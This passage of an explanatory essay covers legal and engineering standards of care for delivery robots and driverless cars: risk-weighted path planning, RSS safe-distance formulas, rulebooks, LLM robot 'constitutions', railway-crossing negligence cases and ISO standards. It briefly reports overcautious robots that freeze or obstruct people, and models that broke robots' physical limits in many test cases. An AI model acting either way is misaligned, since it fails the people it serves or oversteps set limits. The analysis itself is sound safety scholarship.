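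Tolksdorf and colleagues objected that the 2023 planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A driver cannot predict what a car in their blind spot will do, even if that car's sensors track the driver perfectly. Tolksdorf's planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car's movements. In 683 simulated scenarios of merging, turning and motorway driving, the version that balanced both viewpoints raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with a selfish version, but cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. At one junction, the selfish car turned ahead of another vehicle, while the balanced one waited.

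These percentages depend on uncertainty levels that the researchers set by hand, and the other vehicles did not react to the car. But the idea suits robots on pavements well. Someone watching for a bus with their back to the robot may step sideways at any moment, so the robot should leave them more room than it would leave a person who has seen it.

### The path missing from the list

Suppose the robot takes Path B and hits the child. Path B may have been the better of the two paths, but a court hearing a negligence claim would also ask about precautions the company did not take. If the robot had slowed down 10 m earlier, it might have had a Path C with an expected harm of only 0.5 to each person.

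The planner cannot choose Path C unless it is designed to look that far ahead. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' examples, the planner predicts movements over the next two seconds, and a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s covers only 3 m in that time. The 2023 planner also adds up risks only to people the car has detected, so its total leaves out the risk to a child hidden by the bus shelter. A reasonable operator would slow the robot near the shelter anyway. Other precautions, such as a softer bumper or a quieter route, are not paths, so the planner cannot choose them.

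The cap has a similar limitation, because if a robot reaches the stop too fast, every remaining path may exceed the maximum acceptable risk. The 2023 planner then ignores comfort and delay and minimises the risk cost. That is sensible in the final second, but the operator would still have to explain why the robot had no acceptable path left.

### What a second of delay is worth

Even if Path C is on the list, the planner may reject it. Suppose that Path C takes ten seconds longer than Path A and that the designers count each second of delay as equal to 0.3 millionths of expected harm. Path C's total is then 4 millionths, 1 for harm and 3 for delay, while Path A's is 3, all for harm. Because the planner picks the lowest total, the robot takes Path A and exposes the people at the stop to three times as much expected harm to save the customer ten seconds.

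Converting the delay weight into money makes the trade easier to judge. If a serious injury costs $1 million, 0.3 millionths of one is worth 30 cents, so at 30 cents a second the designers have valued the robot's time at $1,080 an hour. At the $12 an hour used in the bus-stop calculation, ten seconds would cost about 3 cents and Path C would clearly be the better choice. The Hand formula also allows safety to be traded against time, but a court can question the figures. An engineer who adjusts a delay weight until the robot drives smoothly may never work out what price it implies.

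### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights and the cap to "social consensus", and suggested that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different ones. Letting a user choose how much danger to impose on strangers is hard to defend. Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguishes the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. One question Hansson asks is whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure, as a delivery company does when it sets its own weights.

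*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) points out that drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and policymakers can rank safety, legality and efficiency differently, so agreement on priorities may be difficult. Regulators have not resolved this. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examined UN, EU, German and British rules and called for clearer regulation of what "safety" and "risk" mean. It found Britain's Automated Vehicles Act the most consistent of them, but still generic.

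For now, engineers decide how much each outcome counts. Li and Okhrin gave their agent 25 points for reaching its destination, and took away 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The agent also lost 15 points for running off the road. Few members of the public would choose that scale, though it did not determine the car's driving by itself, because Li and Okhrin limited expected harm separately.

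A regulator could reasonably set the cap on injury risk and leave comfort settings to companies. In setting the cap, it would have to consider how often each person meets a robot. With a cap of 2.5 in a million on the chance of serious injury per pass, a commuter whom robots pass 1,000 times a year could face a 1 in 400 annual chance of serious injury even if every robot stayed within the cap.

### Errors in very small probabilities

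All these rules depend on probabilities that are hard to check. To tell a risk of 3 in a million from one of 4 in a million, an operator would need roughly 27 million passes along each path, during which about 190 people in total would be seriously injured.

Small errors in a prediction can also produce very large errors in a probability. Suppose a child will be hit if they move 1 m to the side, and the planner predicts their position with a standard deviation of 25 cm. Assuming a bell curve, the chance that the child moves that far is about 32 in a million. If the true standard deviation is 33 cm, the chance is about 1,220 in a million, nearly 40 times as high. Tolksdorf and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in a prediction network developed by Geisslinger's team. The network often gave physically impossible predictions, so they switched to a simpler model whenever a prediction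 exceeded an acceleration limit.

Designers can reply that a planner needs only to rank paths correctly. Underestimating every risk by the same proportion does not change the ranking by total risk, but it can make a path appear to meet the cap when it does not. If the planner underestimates every risk by a third, the true risk on Path B is 3 for each person, so both paths break the cap of 2.5. Errors also differ between people, because a child's movements are harder to predict than a stationary adult's. A company that knows this should widen the predicted spread for children or lower the robot's speed, rather than rely on an estimate that looks precise.

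### Age, status and the trolley problem

A robot that gives everyone equal weight may still protect some people less than others. In *Enter Technico*, an engineer's response to a book by Paulo and Kirchmair, Hölzer (2025) points out that small people are harder for sensors to detect and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, argues that policymakers must decide how much of this unequal treatment to accept.

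The harm formula partly accounts for a child's vulnerability without using age, because it includes mass. When a 50 kg robot moving at 1.5 m/s hits a stationary 20 kg child, the formula gives the child an effective collision speed of about 1.1 m/s, compared with 0.6 m/s for a 75 kg adult. With a two-tonne car, the difference almost disappears. But Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the formula to road crashes, so a robot company would need its own injury data before relying on it.

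Public debate has focused on a different kind of discrimination. The Moral Machine, an online survey, collected 40 million answers about whom a driverless car should save when it cannot save everyone. It used versions of the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle of whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Respondents tended to spare young people and people of high status. Hölzer notes that current sensors cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and that German law forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics when harm is unavoidable.

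The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Hölzer describes a smaller study by Bigman and Gray in which 79.7% of participants preferred to save people of high status when they had to choose a side. Only 12.7% did when they could choose to treat both sides equally. Paulo and Kirchmair's book reports that 81.6% still wanted to save the larger group when they had this option. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6% preferring equal treatment.

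A trolley problem also leaves out most of what a robot's designers have to decide, because it fixes the outcomes and usually leaves no time to slow down. Hölzer concludes that braking should be the default in a crash, since swerving creates dangers that the car cannot reliably estimate. Designers still have to make everyday choices, such as how much room the car should give a cyclist when overtaking. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries about ordinary traffic risks. Preferences were very similar across cultures, and the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident. Surveys like this are more useful than trolley problems for setting weights, although a majority's preference does not prove that a company took reasonable care.

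### How cautious an agent should be

Expected harm also leaves out an agent's attitude to risk, meaning how it chooses between options that are equally good on average but differ in how much their outcomes vary. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with two coin tosses. One pays 10 for heads and costs 1 for tails. The other pays 1,000,010 for heads and costs 1,000,001 for tails. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but most people would refuse the second.

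A robot may have to choose between a 100-in-a-million chance of causing a bruise, with a harm of 0.01, and a one-in-a-million chance of causing the worst injury. The expected harm is the same, so a risk-neutral planner would rank them equally, while a risk-averse one would accept the likelier bruise. Goodall suggests that the penalty for a risk should rise faster than its probability, so that concentrating danger on one person is penalised more than spreading it. A simple version would square each person's expected harm before adding. Path A would then have a penalty of 9 and Path B a penalty of 8, so the robot would take Path B.

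Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two ways of setting an AI agent's attitude to risk. The agent could act as the user's proxy and copy the user's attitude, or it could be an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. A proxy makes sense when the user bears the risk, for instance when an assistant chooses between a reliable restaurant and a better one that may be full. It makes little sense for a delivery robot, because an impatient customer would be risking someone else's safety.

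Developers can also make a robot too cautious. Geisslinger and colleagues mention the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot that will accept no risk cannot move. San Francisco's stalled taxis showed that stopping can also obstruct people. One argument for risk neutrality is that good and bad luck even out over many decisions. This may be true for a company whose robots make ten million passes a year, but not for a child who breaks a leg. If the robots share a fault, luck may not even out for the company either.

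## Programming a robot to follow safety rules

A planner that minimises expected harm relies on very small probabilities that are hard to check. Many designers therefore add fixed rules, such as a minimum distance from people, which the robot must obey even if its cost function ranks another path higher. Engineers can check the robot's logs to see whether it kept that distance, and can sometimes prove that software that follows the rule will never cause a certain kind of collision.

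In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver assistance and automated driving systems, argued for proving that self-driving cars are safe rather than showing it statistically. They put the human rate in the United States at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assumed that society would expect machines to do a thousand times better. Demonstrating that on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Injuries can be measured over fewer miles because they are much more common than deaths. Waymo's 270 million miles are strong evidence about injuries, but a company with a few dozen new pavement robots has no such record.

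### Why "never injure a human" is not enough

The most famous rule for robots is the First Law in Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, which forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) notes that roboticists in 2009 said they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because nobody knew how to program a law written in English. Language models have largely removed that obstacle.

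Any movement near people carries some chance of injury, and even a stationary robot can endanger them by being in the way. A robot that took Asimov's First Law literally would therefore have no permissible action. Before a robot can follow the law, somebody has to decide how small a chance of injury is acceptable.

Driverless cars have the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it, and that a rule against being there would keep it off the road. They therefore replaced the aim of never being in a collision with the aim of never causing one. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts this aim, but describes a guarantee that covers only the next one or two seconds.

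### Deriving a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that the Mobileye researchers proposed, turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Never run into whoever is ahead.
2. Leave enough room when moving into another lane.
3. Do not insist on right of way when others fail to give it.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing a different one.

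"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a formal interpretation of the duty of care, though in negligence law RSS is closer to a standard of care.

The first rule requires a vehicle to keep far enough back to stop in the worst case that it has to consider. The calculation uses six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Delivery robot |
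|---|---|---|
| v | The robot's speed | 1.5 or 0.5 m/s |
| ρ | Its response time | 0.3 s |
| a | The most it could accelerate while responding | 0.5 m/s² |
| b | The least it will brake after responding | 2 m/s² |
| u | The speed of whoever is ahead, moving the same way | 0 (standing still) |
| B | The hardest that whoever is ahead could brake | Not needed when u is 0 |

In the worst case, the robot is speeding up when the danger appears. During the response time it covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes, and covers another (v + aρ)² / 2b before it stops. Meanwhile, the vehicle or person ahead brakes as hard as possible and stops after u² / 2B. The safe distance, d, is the robot's total minus the distance covered by whoever is ahead:

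d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

If the result is negative, d is zero. For a person standing still in the delivery robot's path, the last term disappears:

| | At 1.5 m/s | At 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while responding | 0.47 m | 0.17 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 0.68 m | 0.11 m |
| Safe distance | 1.15 m | 0.28 m |

If the person is 1 m ahead, the robot complies only at the lower speed. At full speed, it could still be moving at almost 0.8 m/s when it reached them.

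RSS treats a situation as dangerous once the gap falls below d. After the response time, the robot must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. A robot that starts at a safe distance and always follows this rule cannot hit anyone from behind, because it still has just enough room to stop when the danger begins. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, and generates code from the verified model so that the proof still holds.

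The proof holds only while its assumptions are true. If wet leaves halve the robot's braking, it needs 1.83 m at full speed, so the 1.15 m it calculated is no longer safe. If the robot mistakes a child for part of a reflection, it will not calculate a distance to the child.

The formula also leaves out how badly a collision would hurt someone, so a 5 kg robot and a 500 kg robot with the same brakes would need the same gap. It gives only a maximum speed, which may not be the best one. With a person standing 1 m ahead, the robot could comply at up to 1.36 m/s, but a jury might well think that too fast beside children.

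### Turning foreseeability into numbers

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) depends on what the robot may assume about other people. Suppose a car is following another at 20 m/s, responds in half a second without speeding up and brakes at 5 m/s². It needs a gap of about 17 m if the car ahead will never brake harder than 6 m/s², but 30 m if the car ahead might brake at 10 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that regulators should settle these figures, since the most cautious assumptions would bring traffic to a halt.

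The IEEE, an engineering association, addressed this problem in IEEE 2846, a technical standard published in April 2022. The standard lists the assumptions about other road users that designers of automated driving systems must consider. In slides introducing it, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each driving scenario, designers assume limits on quantities such as another road user's speed, acceleration, response time and change of direction. For example, they assume a maximum speed for a pedestrian crossing the road.

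Choosing a maximum pedestrian speed is difficult because people move at such different speeds. The studies listed in the slides report average speeds of 1.5 m/s at one kind of crossing, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers, and in one case a running speed of 12.4 m/s, about as fast as the fastest sprinter ever recorded. A car programmed for the highest of these speeds could hardly drive through a town, but programming it for 1.5 m/s would leave it unprepared for any child who ran.

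The delivery robot's speed limit is just as sensitive to these assumptions. With a person 1 m ahead and the same brakes and response time, the highest speed that lets it stop before contact is:

| What the person might do | Robot's highest speed |
|---|---|
| Stand still | About 1.36 m/s |
| Move towards the robot, then stop on noticing it | About 0.82 m/s |
| Run at the robot at 2 m/s without stopping | About 0.16 m/s |

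The second row uses an example from the RSS paper, in which a standing pedestrian accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows at the same rate, covering 50 cm. The third row is an invented case of a child looking the other way. All three speeds come from the same formula, so whoever chooses the assumption is in effect choosing the standard of care.

Some of the assumptions in RSS are too generous to the vehicle. In the example with the 50 cm allowance, a car need only be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around the pedestrian. A delivery robot could therefore comply while passing 1 m from a waiting child without slowing down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also permit the assumption that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not jump out, but a reasonable operator could not assume the same about a child behind a bus shelter. Another reason for regulators to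 choose the figures is that Mobileye sells driving systems whose responsibility these definitions would limit.

According to the IEEE working group's page, *WG*, IEEE 2846 covers only road vehicles, does not deal with perception errors and does not guarantee a safe system. A separate guide, IEEE 3321-2024, helps designers choose values for their assumptions. A fleet operator can also use its own logs. If the logs show that one child in 10,000 runs towards a robot, the operator can no longer leave that behaviour out of its assumptions.

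### What to do when rules conflict

In Asimov's story *Runaround*, a robot circles a pool of selenium because the order to fetch it and the law to protect itself are equally strong. Real robots need a way to resolve such conflicts. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used at nuTonomy, a driverless car company. A "rulebook" is a set of rules ranked by priority. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score for how far the outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against harm might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The car chooses the outcome with the lowest score on the highest-ranked rule, and uses lower-ranked rules only to break ties.

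Ranking the rules removes the hidden trade-off between safety and other goals that a weighted sum can contain. A planner that gave too much weight to delay accepted three times the expected harm at the bus stop to save ten seconds. If a rule on expected harm ranks above a rule on delay, the robot will not accept more expected harm to save any amount of time. But a strict ranking makes the robot too cautious, because it would also wait an hour to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a bruise. Designers can prevent this by giving the safety rule a score of zero below some level of risk, so they still have to decide what risk is acceptable.

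Rulebooks can leave some priorities undecided. A regulator could rank the safety rules and let companies add lower-priority rules on comfort or local driving habits. Censi and colleagues prove that such additions never reverse a preference the original rulebook had settled.

The rulebook's treatment of fault is more questionable. In one example, a car can either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ahead of avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. That is sensible in this example, but suppose a child has run in front of the car and the car can miss the child only by scraping a parked van. If the scrape would be the car's fault and hitting the child would not, the same ranking would favour hitting the child, whereas a careful driver would scrape the van.

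Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the federal transport ministry, published 20 rules on this conflict in 2017. The rules require vehicles to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. In an unavoidable accident, they forbid any choice between people based on personal features such as age or sex. Those who take part in creating the risks of mobility must also not sacrifice people who do not, so a car could not, for example, save its passengers by swerving into a pedestrian on the pavement.

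The Commission thought that true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend too much on the situation to be standardised. It also forbade offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Engineers could reasonably disagree about where permissible injury reduction ends and forbidden offsetting begins. The rules clearly require a car to damage a van rather than hit a child, but they do not specify how fast it should drive past a bus stop.

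### Rules in plain language

Google DeepMind's robotics researchers have tried giving robots much longer lists of rules in ordinary English. Sermanet and colleagues call such a list a "constitution" and place it at the start of a language model's instructions. They had a model generate dangerous versions of everyday scenes, such as a small child beside a robot, and write rules to prevent the harm. In one test, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model rejected the instruction, citing a rule about fire hazards, and proposed turning the stove off first.

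To evaluate constitutions, the researchers built a benchmark called ASIMOV and compared models' judgments with people's. The best constitution produced 84.3% agreement, more than human-written rules or no rules did. An automatic process that amended rules to cover awkward cases raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Long, detailed constitutions remained more effective when the underlying model was compromised, while short ones depended more on the model already behaving well.

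Knowing a rule is also easier than applying it to what a camera shows. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested the leading models of September 2025 on a second version of ASIMOV. The three strongest models identified the likely injury from a written description 92.3% of the time on average. Models that had to obey a particular robot's physical limits, such as a ban on lifting more than 20 kg, broke them in 38.6% to 75% of cases. When judging the last moment to prevent an accident in a video, the best model was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average. In that time, the delivery robot travels more than 1.1 m at full speed, further than the gap between it and the child.

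Newer models do better. On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans tasks for a robot and passes instructions to other software that moves the robot's body. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it outperforms other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. In their tests, it stopped a humanoid when a person came close and restarted it only when the area was clear. Parada (2026) introduced a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. The benchmark tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a human for help when unsure.

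These tests evaluate the model, not the whole robot. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because the benchmark does not certify a complete system or settle what a given robot may do at a given site. Language models are most useful for recognising situations that no programmer listed, such as a child reaching for a hot pan. To make a robot stop in time, a designer would do better to rely on a simple distance rule and the force and speed limits in industrial safety standards, and to ensure that the language model cannot override them.

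### Holmes and Cardozo at the railway crossing

American judges also disagreed about fixed rules when cars began to meet trains. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the US Supreme Court considered the death of Nathan Goodman, whose truck was hit by a train at a crossing in daylight. A building had blocked his view until he was about 20 feet from the track. He had slowed to 5 or 6 mph, and the train was going at least 60 mph. His widow won at trial, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment because Goodman had been careless of his own safety. Holmes, writing for the Court, held that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is near must stop and get out to look. Juries usually decide what due care requires, but Holmes wrote that a clear standard "should be laid down once for all by the Courts".

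The U.S. Supreme Court changed the rule less than seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co* (1934). John Pokora, an ice dealer, was driving his truck across four railway tracks in Springfield, Illinois, where parked box cars hid the main line. He stopped, looked and listened, and heard no bell or whistle, but a passenger train hit his truck as he drove on. The lower courts held that he had been negligent. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back for a jury to consider.

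Cardozo, by then a member of the Court, explained how Holmes's rule could fail. Drivers rarely got out to look, and getting out might not help. A train at 30 mph covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so a driver could see an empty track, walk back to the truck and drive into the path of a train. Getting out could even be dangerous. Cardozo warned against applying rules made for ordinary situations to extraordinary ones, especially rules with "no background of experience" behind them. The Court limited *Goodman* accordingly.

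A robot does not have the difficulty Pokora would have had, because it can keep watching the track while it moves. But Cardozo's warning about experience applies strongly to robots, since people have had decades to develop habits around cars and only a few years around delivery robots. San Francisco's driverless taxis followed a rule for dark traffic signals that works at a single junction but failed in a large power cut.

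Fixed rules still have advantages that Holmes would recognise. If a robot must keep a set distance from people, its maker knows what to build, an inspector can measure whether it complies, and pedestrians can learn what to expect. Pennsylvania's courts required drivers always to stop, look and listen at railroad crossings, a rule that *Follmer v. Pennsylvania Railroad* describes as "imperative and unbending", partly because it also protected passengers on the trains. A fixed rule makes most sense where one party's judgment can endanger other people, as a robot's can.

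Engineers have to program the robot's rules in advance, so they cannot leave the decision to a jury, as Cardozo did. A court can still ask afterwards whether a reasonable company would have chosen that rule for that pavement, and whether it should have changed the rule after earlier incidents. Unlike the permanent standard Holmes wanted, a robot's rules can be revised within hours.

Many traffic rules for human drivers already combine a fixed requirement with a judgment. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) translates the part of Britain's Highway Code on junctions into logic that a computer can apply. Under the Code, drivers at a stop sign with a solid white line must stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap. A program can easily check that a car has stopped, but a designer must decide what counts as a safe gap. An RSS-style formula can supply a figure, and a court could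 decide whether that figure is reasonable.

### Breaking a traffic rule to avoid an injury

A careful driver will sometimes break a traffic rule to avoid hitting someone. Censi and colleagues describe a car that cannot stop before an obstacle but can miss it by crossing a double line into an empty lane. Their rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above keeping to the lane, so the car crosses the line. The fifth RSS rule requires a vehicle to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, even when somebody else created the danger.

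Negligence law generally allows this. Section 15 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts excuses a person who breaks a safety statute if obeying it would have created a greater risk of physical harm. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a car hit two people from behind as they walked along a highway. A statute required them to walk facing oncoming traffic, but they had used the other side because it was much less busy. New York's highest court held that breaking the statute did not automatically make them negligent. In England, breaking the Highway Code does not by itself prove negligence, though either side in a lawsuit may rely on it as evidence.

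A company should not use this excuse when its robot acts for convenience rather than to prevent an injury, for example by mounting the kerb to get round a queue. The excuse would also help little if the robot could have braked, or if it created the emergency by arriving too fast. Holmes made a similar point about Goodman, who could not rely on a last-moment emergency because he should have slowed down earlier.

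The robot must also be right about the danger. If it mistakenly detects a child and swerves into a cycle lane, it may injure a cyclist. Designers should therefore require stronger evidence for swerving than for braking, and make the robot check that the space it would enter is clear. They should also make it record why it broke the rule. In Sartor and colleagues' simulation, software monitors log each apparent violation, and a separate component then determines whether an exception applies.

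Suppose a child at the bus stop falls in front of the delivery robot and the robot cannot stop in time. If the road beside it is empty, the robot should drive off the kerb, even if a local bylaw confines it to the pavement. If a cyclist is coming, it should stay on the pavement and brake as hard as it can. If it had passed the stop at 0.5 m/s, it would have needed only 28 cm to stop and would probably not have had to choose.

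## What technical standards and industry practice prove

A company whose robot has hit a child at a bus stop may tell the court that the robot met a published safety standard, or that its competitors program their robots the same way. Either fact would help its case, but neither proves that it took reasonable care, because standards and customs reflect the level of care an industry has settled on, and that level can be too low.

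### The tugs without working radios

The leading American case on custom is another Learned Hand decision about barges. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered harbour in fair weather, met a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strong winds, but neither master heard it, because the tugs' owner had supplied no radios and the masters' own sets did not work. Four other tows had taken shelter after a milder forecast earlier that day.

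In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held tugs without radios liable even though most tug companies did not supply them. Hand (1932) accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but he refused to let an industry set its own test, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a tug had no other way to get the same weather warnings.

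*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says that tugs commonly went without radios at the time. It argues that voluntary AI standards can carry legal weight even where no law requires them, because American courts ask what is reasonable and not merely what is common. That is right, but Hand decided the case on narrower ground. He found "no custom at all", since some tugs had radios and some did not, and he thought the operators who considered radios necessary were right.

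Delivery-robot companies are in a similar position. Serve slowed its robots around bus shelters after its crash in Chicago. A competitor that still passes shelters at full speed would struggle to prove that this is a settled custom, and the child's lawyer could use Serve's change to show that slowing down is practical. But Serve's change alone would not prove that other companies are careless, because a court would still have to consider the burden of slowing down.

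English courts give established practice some weight too. Under *Stokes*, the case on employers with special knowledge, an employer may follow a general practice that has long worked without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it is clearly bad. Few practices for pavement robots are old enough to qualify, and an operator whose logs record many near misses already has newer knowledge of the risk.

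### Breaking a statute and meeting a standard

Many US states apply a stricter rule, negligence per se, to violations of safety statutes. Someone who breaks such a statute without an excuse is negligent, even if the conduct otherwise seems reasonable. Section 14 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts limits the rule to the type of accident the statute is designed to prevent and the class of victims it is designed to protect. Hand applied a similar limit in the tug case. He set aside a federal statute that required some ships to carry radio transmitters, because its purpose was to let ships call for help, not to let them hear forecasts.

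Suppose a city limits delivery robots to 1 m/s to protect pedestrians, and a robot hits the child at 1.5 m/s. In a state that applies the rule to local ordinances, the operator is negligent per se, though the child must still prove that the extra speed caused the injury. If the operator's only breach were failing to display its permit number, that breach would not help the child's claim. English courts have no equivalent rule. They may treat a breach as evidence of negligence, and they allow a separate claim for breach of statutory duty only where Parliament intended one.

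A technical standard usually has less force than a statute, because companies can choose whether to follow it. Whether a company followed a voluntary standard is evidence of whether it took care. Compliance does not rule out negligence, since even full compliance with a statute does not do so under section 16 of the Restatement. A committee writing for robots in general cannot know that one robot's route passes a school bus stop, and standards go out of date quickly. The 2025 revision of the main standard for industrial robots took nearly eight years and was the first major one since 2011, according to OEM Magazine.

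### Standards written for workplaces

A standard helps a company most when it covers the danger that injured the claimant. Most robot standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and few of them cover dangers to bystanders.

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal or commercial use | 2014 edition; its replacement was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 |
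| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and the systems built around them | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Industrial robots that share space with workers | 2016 edition, marked for revision; the new ISO 10218 includes its requirements |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively balance, including two-legged ones | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles and other products | Third edition published in March 2023 |

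ISO 10218 does not cover consumer products or service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). According to ISO, the draft standard for balancing robots applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A company that sells a humanoid for the home therefore gains little by citing either standard.

ISO 13482 is more relevant to bystanders. ISO says the new edition sets requirements that account for physical contact between people and robots. But a draft of it (ISO, 2024) contained no requirements for robots taking part in road traffic, which leaves a gap whenever a delivery robot crosses a street. ISO 25874, which is still a working draft, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots. In that project, ISO recognises that service robots may meet people of "any age or ability".

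### How hard a robot may hit someone

ISO/TS 15066 limits how hard a robot may touch a worker. It divides the body into 29 areas and sets the limits at the onset of pain, according to Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute. Robotiq, which makes robot grippers, cites a maximum squeezing force of 140 newtons (N), about the weight of a 14 kg object, for the chest or fingers, and 65 N for the face.

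For most of the body, the limit for a brief bump is twice the limit for squeezing. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots explains that squeezing can do significant damage to a trapped hand, whereas people can take a much harder knock.

The specification estimates the force of a bump by treating the body as a spring:

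F = v√(kμ)

Here v is the robot's speed and k is the stiffness of the body part. The quantity μ combines the masses of the robot, M, and the person, m, as Mm / (M + m). The specification gives an adult's chest a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre. If the 50 kg delivery robot hits a 20 kg child in the chest, and the child's chest is equally stiff, the forces are:

| | At 1.5 m/s | At 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
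| Hard front | About 900 N | About 300 N |
| Soft bumper (10 N per millimetre) | About 480 N | About 160 N |

The limit for a bump to the chest is 280 N, so the robot meets it only if it slows down and has a soft bumper. Even then, meeting the limit is little evidence that the child is safe, because the limit is for adults at work. Fraunhofer's researchers found few studies of impacts on volunteers, and nobody runs such tests on small children. The robot's lid may also be level with a toddler's face. The calculation doesn't cover what happens if the child falls into the road, or what a robot is carrying. Nelson Shea asks whether a robot with limited force is acceptable if it is holding a knife.

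### Home humanoids and changing software

Humanoids will soon work alongside people without fences, but *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the standards for this are not ready. It quotes Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who describes homes full of children, pets and half-hidden objects. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in learning from failures. iMerit has a commercial interest in that view, but Koetsier is right that a polished demonstration does not show how a robot will handle rare situations. Researchers have not filled the gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards.

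China has moved faster. Its market regulator recently approved six national standards for humanoids, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). They take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Many of the other figures measure competence, such as the requirement that a robot succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable with parcels, but not with a pan of boiling water beside a visitor. E Lei, who helped draft the standards, describes the figures as minimums, and a negligence court would treat them the same way. China also plans at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100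 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

A robot can also change after it passes a test. Ingold points out that American consumer safety rules assume a product stays much the same once it leaves the factory, whereas a home robot may learn from its owner and receive frequent updates. In the bus-stop example, the fleet of 1,400 robots would take about 80 days to make the 2.2 million injury-free passes the operator needed to justify full speed. If the operator updated the software every month, no version would complete that many passes. The operator would have to explain why results from older versions still applied, perhaps because the update had not affected detection or braking.

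### What a safety case can do in court

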